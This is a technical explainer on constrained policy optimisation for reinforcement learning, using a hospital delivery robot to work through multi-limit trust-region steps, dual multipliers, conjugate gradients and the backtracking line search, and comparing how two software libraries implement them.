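# Keeping reinforcement learning policies within several safety limits at once by line search

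## Safety limits as bounds on expected cost

Constrained policy optimisation trains a machine, most often a robot, to do a task well while keeping each of several kinds of harm or expense below a fixed limit. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each small update, the algorithm computes a change in behaviour that should improve performance without exceeding any limit, then checks it. If a check fails, the algorithm tries a smaller version of the same change. Numerical analysts call this repeated shrinking a backtracking line search.

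Take a delivery robot in a hospital. At every moment the robot is in some *state* (its position, its speed, its battery charge, the people nearby) and takes an *action*, such as a command to its wheels. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action comes a *reward*, a number, which here is larger the sooner a parcel arrives. One delivery run from start to finish is an *episode*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

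$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Training algorithms rely heavily on the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in a given state. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the total reward the robot can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows its policy, and let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the total if it takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy. The advantage is $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. If the robot can expect 40 points from its current state, and 43 if it first turns up the ramp, then turning up the ramp has an advantage of 3. A policy improves when probability moves towards actions with positive advantage. Advantages are defined the same way for costs,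 where a positive value means that the action leads to a higher expected cost than the policy's average.

The usual way to add safety requirements is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) In the version that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, work with, there are $m$ cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_m$ beside the reward, and each has its own limit $d_1, \dots, d_m$. Every cost has an expected discounted total $J_{C_i}(\pi)$, which has the same form as $J(\pi)$ with $C_i$ in place of $R$. A policy is *feasible* if all of these totals are at or under their limits, and the feasible set is

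$$\Pi_C = \{\pi : J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The task is to find the policy in $\Pi_C$ with the highest $J(\pi)$.

The hospital robot has three costs: collisions, energy use and time spent in restricted areas. Suppose it can choose between two routes. The short route is quicker but crowded, and it passes through a restricted ward, while the long route goes around. The example below uses invented numbers and omits discounting to keep the arithmetic simple.

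| Expected cost per run | Short route | Long route | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Energy (watt-hours) | 150 | 210 | 200 |
| Seconds in restricted areas | 20 | 0 | 5 |

Neither route is feasible on its own, because the short one breaks two limits and the long one uses too much energy. But a policy that takes the short route in a quarter of its runs meets all three limits, with expected costs of 0.035 collisions, 195 watt-hours and 5 seconds in restricted areas. The distance between an expected cost and its limit is the *slack*. Here the energy limit has 5 watt-hours of slack, and the restricted-area limit has none, so it binds. Any share of short-route runs between a sixth and a quarter is feasible, and a quarter is best because the short route is faster. The need for a random choice is typical of the framework. Without limits, there is always a best policy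 that picks a single action in each state, but Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this is not true in general with limits.

### Why separate limits

The obvious alternative is to multiply each cost by a fixed weight, subtract these penalties from the reward, and maximise the result.

At the fork, no choice of weights singles out a feasible mix of the two routes. The expected reward and all three expected costs are linear in the share of runs that take the short route, so their weighted sum is too. A linear function is highest at one end of its range, which here means always taking the short route or always taking the long one, and neither is feasible. If the weights balance exactly, every share gives the same weighted sum, so maximizing it gives no reason to choose a quarter over a half.

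Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar case. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a third place between them. It can do this by tossing a coin to choose between the permitted moves, yet no fixed combination of rewards for being in the right place ensures that it learns a policy meeting both requirements. Fixed weights can also fail when no random choices are involved. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, construct a problem with a single variable in which every penalty weight below 1 gives a solution that breaks the limit, while every weight above 1 gives one that stays needlessly far inside it and performs substantially worse as a result. No weight gives the right solution, which lies between these two.

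Where suitable weights exist, the designer still has to find them. Ramirez and colleagues note that a weight has no meaning on its own. It sets how many reward points a collision or a watt-hour is worth, and the costs may all have different units. The weights also interact, so the designer has to choose them jointly.

Roy and colleagues measured how quickly this gets out of hand. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each weight, which meant 7 training runs with one requirement, 49 with two and 343 with all three. With one requirement every weight gave a feasible policy, and many of those policies also did the main task well. With two, only 2 of the 49 runs produced a policy that was both feasible and good at the task.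 With three, none of the 343 did. A finer grid or an expert's guess might have found one, and Roy and colleagues grant that cleverer searching helps somewhat, but each guess costs a full training run. (Achiam and colleagues found training highly sensitive to the penalty even with a single cost.)

A limit has the same units as the quantity it limits, so designers can sometimes set it from known properties of the system. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Kim, Oh and colleagues trained walking controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot under more than ten constraints at once. They could take some limits, such as the permitted range of a joint, directly from the file that describes the robot's body. They were left with three reward coefficients and had to adjust only one. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of a set of test environments for this kind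 of training, makes the same case with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. The designer can instead fix the acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm raise the fine until the car meets it.

Adding all the costs together and limiting only the total can lose much of the benefit of having limits. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, formulates its damage signals as a CMDP by summing the output of several damage models and setting one budget for the total. For the hospital robot, a designer could similarly express each cost as a multiple of its limit and require the three multiples to sum to no more than 3. A policy with 0.10 collisions, 100 watt-hours and 2 restricted seconds per run would score 2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.9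 and pass. Separate limits would reject this policy because it has twice the permitted number of collisions, but under the summed limit its low energy use and restricted time offset the excess.

Limits can be hard to set because a designer may not know what total cost is achievable. Roy and colleagues describe earlier experimenters who first trained without limits just to see what range the costs fell in. They instead use costs that are 1 when some behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, so that a suitably rescaled limit is the largest share of the time the behaviour may occur. Some costs also don't need a limit, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be the better tool for a soft preference. Energy use, for example, belongs in the reward with a weight if the hospital merely prefers a low electricity bill, but it needs a limit if a robot with a flat battery would block the corridor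 to the operating theatre.

### What a limit on an average leaves open

The policy at the fork meets its limit of 5 restricted seconds per run, even though one run in four spends 20 seconds in the ward. The limit allows this because it applies to the expected total, so single episodes can exceed it. *SteinGate* (2026) objects that a large number of safe runs can therefore offset rare catastrophes, and it proposes limits that are more sensitive to bad episodes.

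If a cost is never negative, a limit on its average only weakly bounds how far individual runs can exceed that limit. With an expected total of 5 seconds, at most a quarter of runs can reach 20 seconds and at most one in twenty can reach 100. A cost that counts events gives a more useful bound. Every run with a collision adds at least 1 to the count, so a limit of 0.05 expected collisions also means that at most 5% of runs have any collision. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a construction of this kind to turn a limit on a cumulative cost into a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. It counts the steps spent in unsafe states and requires their expected number to be no larger than the probability that the designer will accept, which is a very tight limit for rare harms.

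The gap between average cost and the cost of bad episodes is large in practice. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested policies from five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, each with a limit of 25 on the expected cost of an episode. The costliest tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average, so they are poor evidence that the problem lies in limiting only the average. But on one task the method of Achiam and colleagues met the limit, with a mean cost of 19, while its costliest tenth of episodes averaged 139. Its return was also low, at 2.9, where three of the other algorithms got more than 25. That result rests on three training runs.

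Discounting also lets a policy satisfy a limit on expected cost and still do badly late in its runs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 500 steps into an episode counts for less than a hundredth of a collision at the start. The implementations that Tetteh and Fleming tested train their value estimates on discounted costs, while the evaluation adds up undiscounted costs. The guarantees of constrained policy optimisation are still useful, but they concern averages. For reasons like these, *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), treats limits on expected cost as a complement to protection that acts at every step while the robot is running.

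### The training loop

A real robot has too many states to list the probability of every action in each one, so a neural network computes the probabilities. The numbers inside the network, its *parameters*, form a long vector $\theta$ that determines the policy. In the networks Achiam and colleagues used, $\theta$ had thousands of entries. Updating the policy means changing $\theta$.

A small move in $\theta$ can change behaviour a lot, or hardly at all, so the algorithm needs a measure of change in the behaviour itself. The usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. In a state $s$, the divergence of a new policy $\pi'$ from the current policy $\pi$ is

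$$D_{KL}(\pi' \| \pi)[s] = \sum_a \pi'(a|s) \log \frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)},$$

which is zero when the two policies give the same probabilities and grows as they part. Raising the share of short-route runs from 25% to 30% gives a divergence of about 0.006 at the fork; raising it to 50% gives about 0.14. Algorithms average this over the states that the current policy visits and cap the average at a small number. OmniSafe's *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a page of documentation for a software library, mentions 0.01 and 0.05 as typical values.

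A *line search* chooses how far to move in a direction that is already fixed. The algorithm first tries the full move from $\theta$ to the proposed new parameters and runs its checks. If any check fails, it tries shorter and shorter moves from $\theta$ along the same line until every check passes or it gives up.

Achiam and colleagues combined these pieces in Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the starting point for later methods in this line. In each round, CPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of episodes, then uses them to estimate how the reward and each cost would respond to small changes in $\theta$, and how much slack each limit has. Estimates of a new policy made from the old policy's data, called *surrogates*, are reliable only near the old policy, so CPO confines the step to a *trust region*, the set of policies within a fixed average KL divergence of the current one.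 Among the steps in that region estimated to meet every limit, CPO proposes the one with the largest estimated gain in reward. If there are none, it proposes a recovery step chosen only to lower the violated cost. A backtracking line search then shortens the proposed step until it passes the checks, and the next round starts from the resulting policy. Achiam and colleagues presented CPO as the first general-purpose algorithm of its kind to guarantee that every policy during training comes close to meeting the limits. Their theory covers any number of limits, but each of their experiments had only one.

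## How one step is proposed under all the limits

CPO has to predict the reward and costs of each candidate policy from the current policy's data. An exact formula connects any two policies:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $d^{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which the new policy $\pi'$ visits state $s$, scaled so that the frequencies add up to 1. The formula averages the current policy's advantages over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns this average per step into a total per episode. The same formula holds for every cost, but $d^{\pi'}$ is unknown until the robot has run the new policy.

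CPO gets around this by using the state frequencies of the current policy, $d^{\pi}$. For cost $i$ this gives the surrogate

$$J_{C_i}(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_{C_i}^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

and the surrogate for reward has the same form. The approach comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), or TRPO, a method without cost limits that Achiam and colleagues extended. The recorded actions come from the current policy too, so the algorithm weights each one by the ratio $\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$. An action that the new policy would take twice as often counts double.

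At the hospital robot's fork, the best mix sends 25% of runs down the short route and averages 5 restricted seconds per run. The short route has a cost advantage of 20 − 5 = 15, and the long route has one of 0 − 5 = −5. If a new policy raises the share of short-route runs to 30%, the surrogate predicts an average increase of 0.30 × 15 − 0.70 × 5 = 1 restricted second per run. This prediction is exact because every run passes the fork once under any policy.

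The surrogate has errors when an early choice affects how often the robot faces a later one. Suppose the ward has a side door. Half the time the robot leaves by it at once, and otherwise it crosses the whole ward, which takes 40 seconds. A new policy takes the short route in 30% of runs instead of 25% and, once inside, crosses the ward 60% of the time instead of 50%. Its true cost is 0.30 × 0.60 × 40 = 7.2 seconds. The surrogate gives 7.0 because it applies the change inside the ward only to the 25% of runs that currently get there. Halving both changes reduces the error from 0.2 to 0.05. For small steps, the error shrinks faster than the step does, so CPO can rely on surrogates near the current policy.

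### The trust-region problem

From the current policy $\pi_k$, CPO looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\begin{aligned}\max_\theta\;\;& \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\\ \text{subject to}\;\;& \hat J_{C_i}(\pi_\theta)\le d_i\;\text{ for every } i,\\ & \bar D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta,\end{aligned}$$

where $\hat J_{C_i}(\pi_\theta)$ is the surrogate for cost $i$ given above, with $\pi_k$ as the current policy, $\bar D_{KL}$ is the average KL divergence and $\delta$ is the size of the trust region. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would provably respect every limit. It adds a penalty for moving away from the current policy to the objective and to each cost, but with $\gamma$ close to 1 the penalties are so steep that the steps might be very small. A fixed trust region allows larger steps in exchange for a weaker guarantee.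 *Trust Region Policy Optimization* makes the same trade, and it also swaps a cap on the divergence in every single state, which would mean one constraint per state, for a cap on the average.

Solving even this problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so CPO replaces each part with a simple local approximation. Write $\Delta = \theta - \theta_k$ for the step. Four quantities, all estimated from the batch, describe the situation at the current policy:

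- $g$, the gradient of the reward surrogate, which points in the direction in parameter space where predicted reward rises fastest;
- $b_i$, the gradient of the surrogate for cost $i$;
- $c_i = J_{C_i}(\pi_k) - d_i$, the current violation of limit $i$, which is negative when there is slack;
- $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence, which describes how strongly each combination of parameter changes alters behaviour.

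The approximate problem is then

$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i+b_i^\top\Delta\le 0\;\text{ for every } i,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta.$$

The divergence needs a quadratic term because both its value and its gradient are zero at the current policy. TRPO measures the divergence from the old policy to the new one rather than the reverse, but the two have the same second derivatives at this point. The trust region becomes an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and each limit becomes a flat boundary that may cut through it. CPO looks for the point inside the ellipsoid, on the permitted side of every boundary, that lies furthest in the direction of $g$.

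### What the multipliers do

This problem has as many unknowns as the network has parameters. The policy that Achiam and colleagues trained for a simulated humanoid had 102 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and 10 actions, or about 9,000 parameters. With three limits, an equivalent problem has four unknowns.

To get there, put a price on everything the step uses up. Let $\nu_i \ge 0$ be the price of one unit of cost $i$, and $\lambda \ge 0$ the price of KL divergence. These prices are the *multipliers*. Subtracting the priced quantities from the predicted gain in reward gives

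$$g^\top\Delta-\sum_i\nu_i\,(c_i+b_i^\top\Delta)-\lambda\big(\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta-\delta\big).$$

At fixed prices, the best step is the one where the gradient of this expression is zero, which means $g - B\nu = \lambda H\Delta$, where $B$ is the matrix with the cost gradients as its columns. Hence

$$\Delta=\frac1\lambda\,H^{-1}(g-B\nu).$$

For any choice of prices, the maximum of the priced expression is at least as large as the gain of every permitted step. So the best prices are those that make this upper bound as low as possible. Substituting the step back in gives the *dual problem*:

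$$\min_{\lambda\ge0,\;\nu\ge0}\;\frac{1}{2\lambda}\big(g^\top H^{-1}g-2r^\top\nu+\nu^\top S\nu\big)-\nu^\top c+\lambda\delta,$$

with $r = B^\top H^{-1}g$ and $S = B^\top H^{-1}B$. It has $m+1$ unknowns for $m$ limits. Because the original problem is convex, the lowest upper bound equals the best achievable gain whenever some step meets every limit with room to spare. Achiam and colleagues write the dual as a maximisation with the signs reversed. Their printed version ends in $\lambda\delta/2$, as does the one in OmniSafe's documentation, but that term belongs to a trust region defined without the factor ½. Combined with the definition above, it would give steps that use only half the permitted divergence.

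In the formula for the step, each multiplier $\nu_i$ sets how much of cost gradient $i$ to subtract from the reward gradient. If a limit does not bind, its multiplier is zero and it has no effect on the step. If it binds, its multiplier takes the value that makes the step end exactly on the limit's boundary. $H^{-1}$ then shrinks the step along directions where small parameter changes alter behaviour a lot, and $1/\lambda$ sets its length. If no limit binds, the step is TRPO's, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives as $H^{-1}g$ multiplied by $\sqrt{2\delta/(g^\top H^{-1}g)}$.

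The multipliers serve the same purpose as the hand-chosen penalty weights from the previous section, but CPO computes them, so the designer doesn't have to worry about their units. If every reward is ten times larger, all the multipliers are too, and the step stays the same. If the designer measures energy in joules instead of watt-hours, the energy cost and limit grow, and the energy multiplier shrinks by the same factor.

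### A step in three parameters

In this example, the policy has three parameters, $x$, $y$ and $z$. $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.5$, so the step can have a length of at most 1. The reward gradient is $g = (3, 2, 1)$. One limit allows $x$ to increase by at most 0.2 ($b_1 = (1,0,0)$, $c_1 = -0.2$), and the other allows $y$ to increase by at most 0.5 ($b_2 = (0,1,0)$, $c_2 = -0.5$). The table shows the best step with no limits, with each limit alone and with both.

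| Limits imposed | Best step | λ | ν₁ | ν₂ | Predicted gain | Limits broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.80, 0.53, 0.27) | 3.74 | – | – | 3.74 | both |
| Δx ≤ 0.2 | (0.20, 0.88, 0.44) | 2.28 | 2.54 | – | 2.79 | Δy ≤ 0.5 |
| Δy ≤ 0.5 | (0.82, 0.50, 0.27) | 3.65 | – | 0.17 | 3.74 | Δx ≤ 0.2 |
| Both | (0.20, 0.50, 0.843) | 1.19 | 2.76 | 1.41 | 2.44 | none |

With both limits in force, the first two parameters stop at their limits of 0.2 and 0.5. The third has no limit, so it takes up the remaining length, $\sqrt{1 - 0.2^2 - 0.5^2} = 0.843$. The multipliers follow from the formula for the step. The step's third component is $1/\lambda$, so $\lambda = 1/0.843 = 1.19$. Its first is $(3 - \nu_1)/\lambda = 0.2$, which gives $\nu_1 = 2.76$, and in the same way $\nu_2 = 1.41$.

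Shortening the unconstrained step until $x$ met its limit would cut it to a quarter of its length and reduce the gain to 0.93. The constrained step gains 2.44 because it changes direction, moving further along the parameter that the limit does not restrict.

Each multiplier is also the rate at which the best predicted gain in reward rises as its limit is loosened. If the first limit rises from 0.20 to 0.21, the gain rises by about 0.028, which is the limit's multiplier, 2.76, times 0.01. The second limit has little effect on its own, with a multiplier of 0.17. When the first limit is also in force, much of the step has to go into $y$ and $z$ instead of $x$, and the second limit's multiplier rises to 1.41. CPO therefore has to solve for all the multipliers together.

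If the reward gradient $g$ in the example were $(3, 2, 0)$, it would be a combination of the two cost gradients, and nothing would be left of it once both limits were in force. Then $\lambda$ would be zero, and the formula for the step would divide by zero. With thousands of parameters and a few limits, this almost never happens exactly.

### Fresh multipliers at every update

The constrained step leaves no slack in either limit in the example. If the gradients stay the same, the best next step is $(0, 0, 1)$, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\nu = (3, 2)$. The right multipliers have changed after one update, and in real training the gradients change too. CPO therefore solves the dual again for each batch instead of reusing the old multipliers.

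Most alternatives keep a running value for each multiplier and adjust it gradually. A *primal-dual* method raises the multiplier by a small amount in proportion to the violation and lowers it when there is slack:

$$\nu_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\nu_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

with a learning rate $\alpha$. Starting from zero in the example, this method would take the unconstrained step first and overshoot the limit on $x$ by 0.60. Only then would $\nu_1$ rise, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ it would rise to 0.006, far from the 2.76 needed. The units here are arbitrary, so a larger $\alpha$ could close the gap, but the multiplier would still respond only after a violation.

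Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a primal-dual method that used the same trust-region steps and an $\alpha$ of 0.01, the better of two values they tried. The primal-dual method usually ended training within its limit but did not stay within it throughout. With a four-legged robot, the cost jumped when the robot learned to run, at around update 350, because the right multiplier rose faster than the method could update the stored one. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 on their simplest robot kept the cost within its limit but could reduce the reward substantially.

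*Trust Region Policy Optimization* gives similar evidence about $\lambda$ by comparing TRPO with an older method that uses a fixed $\lambda$ instead of a fixed cap on the divergence. The older method did well on two easier tasks, but even with the best of several values for $\lambda$ it never got a simulated hopper or walker to move forwards. TRPO solved all the tasks with the same cap of 0.01.

However, fresh multipliers depend only on the latest batch, so a chance error in a cost estimate directly affects the next step, whereas a slowly adjusted multiplier averages over many batches.

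### Conjugate gradients

Solving the dual requires $H^{-1}g$, and $H^{-1}b_i$ for every limit. For the humanoid policy, $H$ would have about 81 million entries, and inverting it at each update would be far too slow. CPO instead solves $Hv = g$ for $v$ by *conjugate gradients*, which requires only the product of $H$ with one vector at a time and can compute it without forming $H$.

The method starts from $v = 0$ and moves in the direction of the remaining error, $g - Hv$, as far as is useful. It then chooses a new direction that keeps the progress already made. Take two parameters with

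$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad g=(1,1).$$

The first move goes along $(1,1)$ and reaches $(0.4, 0.4)$, where the remaining error is $(0.6, -0.6)$. The second direction is this error plus a fraction of the first direction, or $(0.96, -0.24)$, and moving along it reaches the exact answer, $(1, 0.25)$. In exact arithmetic the method needs at most as many rounds as there are parameters, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer. FSRL, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, stops after ten rounds.

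To multiply $H$ by a vector $p$ without storing the matrix in memory, the program takes the gradient of the average KL divergence, forms its dot product with $p$, and differentiates the result again. FSRL also adds $0.1\,p$ to each product, which keeps the solution from becoming huge along directions that hardly affect behaviour.

How much computation this takes depends on the settings. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* says that conjugate gradients and the line search together take only slightly more computation than the gradient. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), however, says that the method still takes a lot of computation, which grows with the size of the policy, the number of rounds and the size of the batch. Part of the difference comes from how much data goes into each product with $H$. OmniSafe's (2023) code for CPO has a setting that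 uses only every $n$-th recorded state for these products. With a tenth of the states, ten products process about as much data as one gradient on the full batch. *KFCPO* (2025) avoids the repeated rounds by approximating $H$ layer by layer in closed form.

Each extra limit adds one gradient $b_i$, one more run of conjugate gradients to find $H^{-1}b_i$, and a few dot products for $r$ and $S$. It usually also adds a network that estimates the cost's value function, which is used to compute the advantages. With three limits and ten rounds per run, an update needs 40 products with $H$, compared with 10 for TRPO. The robot does not have to collect extra episodes, because the same batch supplies every cost. That matters more on real hardware, where collecting 50,000 steps, the smallest batch that Achiam and colleagues used, would take about 42 minutes at 20 actions per second.

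But each limit adds another quantity to estimate. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, warn that the chance of a wrong gradient grows exponentially with the number of limits. More precisely, the chance that all the estimates are good falls exponentially. If each of ten estimates has an independent 95% chance of being accurate enough, the chance that all ten are is only about 60%. Errors in costs estimated from the same episodes are not independent, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

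### One limit and several limits

With a single limit, the dual has a closed-form solution. The quantities $r$ and $s$ (the single entry of $S$) are then plain numbers, and so is $q = g^\top H^{-1}g$. CPO first works out the unconstrained step. If that step breaks the limit but the trust region still contains steps that meet it, the multipliers are

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-c^2/s}},\qquad \nu=\frac{r+\lambda c}{s}.$$

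The example with only the limit on $x$ has $q = 14$, $r = 3$, $s = 1$ and $c = -0.2$. These values give the 2.28 and 2.54 in the table.

The same algebra works for several limits once it is known which of them bind: $r$ and $c$ become vectors, and division by $s$ becomes multiplication by the inverse of $S$. Finding out which limits bind is the part that needs a small inner optimisation. For two or three limits a program can try every combination, as the table does, and keep the step that breaks no limit and has no negative multiplier. Ten limits would mean 1,024 combinations, so a standard solver for convex problems is the better choice. (The dual has no solution in the cases that call for a recovery step.)

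The inner problem is tiny compared with training the network, but it has put people off. *IPO* (2019) calls its own method for several limits "much easier to implement than CPO". Neither of the two libraries solves the inner problem for several limits. OmniSafe's documentation states the general problem with $m$ limits, but the code computes one cost gradient, takes one limit and uses the closed form. FSRL accepts a list of limits, but its CPO update uses only the first cost. It also rescales the proposed step to length 1 before the line search, so $\lambda$ no longer sets the length. A designer with three limits who uses either library must therefore write the multi-limit step or use a single summed limit. Kim, Lee and Oh have published code for a related trust-region method with several limits, though it usually limits a measure of bad outcomes instead of the plain average.

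Even with one limit, the library code departs from the derivation. Both libraries leave the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ out of the cost surrogate but compare the result with a limit on the cost of a whole episode. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the missing factor is 100, so the code can treat a limit that should bind as far from being reached. OmniSafe's published code also seems to have a sign error. Achiam and colleagues state their closed form for a minimisation, where $g$ points towards lower reward. The code uses the gradient towards higher reward, which reverses the sign of $r$, but it keeps $\nu = (\lambda c - r)/s$. For the example with only the limit on $x$, this gives $\nu = 0$ instead of 2.54, so the proposed step is the unconstrained one and only the line search is left to enforce the limit.

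### Several agents, each with its own limits

A hospital may run several robots that share a goal but have separate limits. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) extended CPO to this case in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (MACPO). All agents share one reward, but each has its own policy, costs and limits. In every round, the agents update one after another in random order. Each solves the problem described above for its own parameters, with its own $g$, $b_i$, $H$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$.

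An agent's reward surrogate uses the new policies of the agents that have already updated in that round. This works because the advantage of a joint action is exactly the sum of the advantage of the first agent's action, the advantage of the second agent's action given the first, and so on. If every agent makes its own term positive, the total is positive.

Costs are harder to separate because, although each cost in MACPO depends directly only on the state and the agent's own action, other agents influence which states come up. If one delivery robot starts using a narrow corridor, a second robot may have more collisions there even if its own policy stays the same. The theoretical version leaves a margin for this, and the more the earlier agents in a round have changed, the less room the later ones have under their cost limits. Gu and colleagues prove that this version satisfies every limit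 in every round. The version for neural networks drops the margin and caps only the average divergence, so the proof does not cover it.

The practical version was tested on simulated robots whose body parts were controlled by different agents. Safety costs fell to about zero, even from unsafe starting policies. The reward never exceeded that of HAPPO, a multi-agent method without safety limits, and was generally lower than that of a second method from the same paper, which adjusts its multipliers gradually.

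## The backtracking line search

CPO's proposed step solves a simplified problem in which every cost changes at a constant rate and the KL divergence is exactly quadratic. Neither is true of a neural network policy, so the step can exceed a cost limit or leave the trust region even with perfect data.

Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of the hospital robot taking the short route, as a network's output usually does. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the short route's probability to the long route's. The robot takes the short route in 25% of runs, and a proposed step would raise this to 50%. The cost gradient predicts 4.1 more restricted seconds per run, but the surrogate rises by 5. The quadratic predicts a KL divergence of 0.113, but the actual value is 0.144. Both predictions are too low because CPO uses local approximations made at 25%, and the step goes too far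 for them to stay accurate. The estimate of $H$ adds further error, because conjugate gradients stop after a few rounds and some programs compute $H$ from only part of the batch.

The line search keeps the direction of the step and reduces its length:

```
given current parameters θ, proposed step Δ, limits d_1 ... d_m
s = 1
repeat up to N times:
    θ_new = θ + s * Δ
    accept θ_new and stop if
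        KL divergence between θ_new and θ  <=  δ
        and surrogate reward of θ_new      >   surrogate reward of θ
        and surrogate cost i of θ_new      <=  d_i    for every i
    s = 0.8 * s
if no s was accepted, keep θ
```

For each value of $s$, the program runs the recorded states through the candidate network to get the new action probabilities, then recomputes the divergence and all the surrogates. This requires no gradients or new episodes, so each try takes little computation compared with finding the step. It also avoids the errors of the linear and quadratic approximations because it computes these quantities directly.

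Shortening the step works because the linear terms dominate when $s$ is small. If every limit has some slack and the predicted gain in reward is positive, some small enough $s$ must pass all the checks. This guarantee doesn't hold for a policy exactly on a limit. CPO may then propose a step along the boundary that leaves the cost unchanged to first order. If the surrogate cost actually rises by $0.05s^2$, every positive $s$ breaks the limit, and the robot keeps its old policy no matter how many scales the program tries.

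### One scale for all the limits

The three-parameter example from the previous section ended with the step $(0.20, 0.50, 0.843)$, which uses up the slack in both limits if the costs are linear. Suppose that the surrogates curve upwards, so that at scale $s$ the two costs differ from their limits by

$$-0.2+0.2s+0.05s^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad-0.5+0.5s+0.25s^2.$$

A positive value means the cost is over its limit. The divergence is $0.5s^2$ with a cap of 0.5, and for simplicity the reward still rises at a constant rate.

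| Scale s | KL divergence | First cost minus limit | Second cost minus limit | Gain in reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.050 | +0.250 | 2.44 | both costs too high |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | −0.008 | +0.060 | 1.95 | second cost too high |
| 0.64 | 0.20 | −0.052 | −0.078 | 1.56 | accepted |

With only the first limit, the search would have stopped at a scale of 0.8. The second limit reduces it to 0.64. Because one scale applies to the whole step, the tightest limit determines how far every parameter moves. The third parameter now moves by 0.54 instead of 0.843, although neither limit restricts it. For a given proposed step, an extra limit can only reduce the accepted scale or leave it unchanged.

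How much gain the line search loses depends on where the curvature comes from. If each cost curves only with its own parameter, the best step within the two curved limits is about $(0.17, 0.37, 0.92)$, with a gain of 2.14. The line search gains 1.56 because it can't change the step's direction.

The shrink factor matters less. The largest scale that passes both cost checks is 0.732, so a search with a factor of 0.8 accepts 0.64 and loses about an eighth of the available length. With a factor of 0.9 the search accepts 0.729 on its fourth try, and with 0.5 it accepts 0.5 on its second. In general, a factor of 0.8 loses at most a fifth of the available length, unless some cost rises as the step shrinks.

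### The tests in two libraries

Achiam and colleagues describe the scales only as powers of some number below 1, up to a "backtrack budget", so programmers have had to choose the details. The table compares two implementations, FSRL and OmniSafe. The entries for FSRL come from its source code, and the acceptance tests for OmniSafe come from the listing in its documentation.

| | FSRL | OmniSafe |
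|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | at most the target (default 0.01) | at most 1.5 times the target |
| Reward, if the current policy is within its limit | must rise | must not fall |
| Reward, if it is over its limit | no test | no test |
| Cost, if the current policy is within its limit | may rise by the slack | may rise by the slack |
| Cost, if it is over its limit | must not rise | must not rise |
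| Shrink factor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Number of tries | 10 | 15 by default, 20 in the documentation's example |

Both libraries measure the divergence from the old policy to the new one, while Achiam and colleagues define it from the new policy to the old. The choice slightly changes the value being checked. For the move from 25% to 50% at the fork, the divergence is 0.131 by the libraries' definition and 0.144 by Achiam and colleagues'.

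Neither reward test is strict. Line searches elsewhere in numerical optimisation often require a step to achieve a fixed fraction of its predicted improvement. OmniSafe's documentation includes a line that computes the predicted improvement, but the acceptance tests it lists never use that value, so a step predicted to bring a large gain can pass with almost none.

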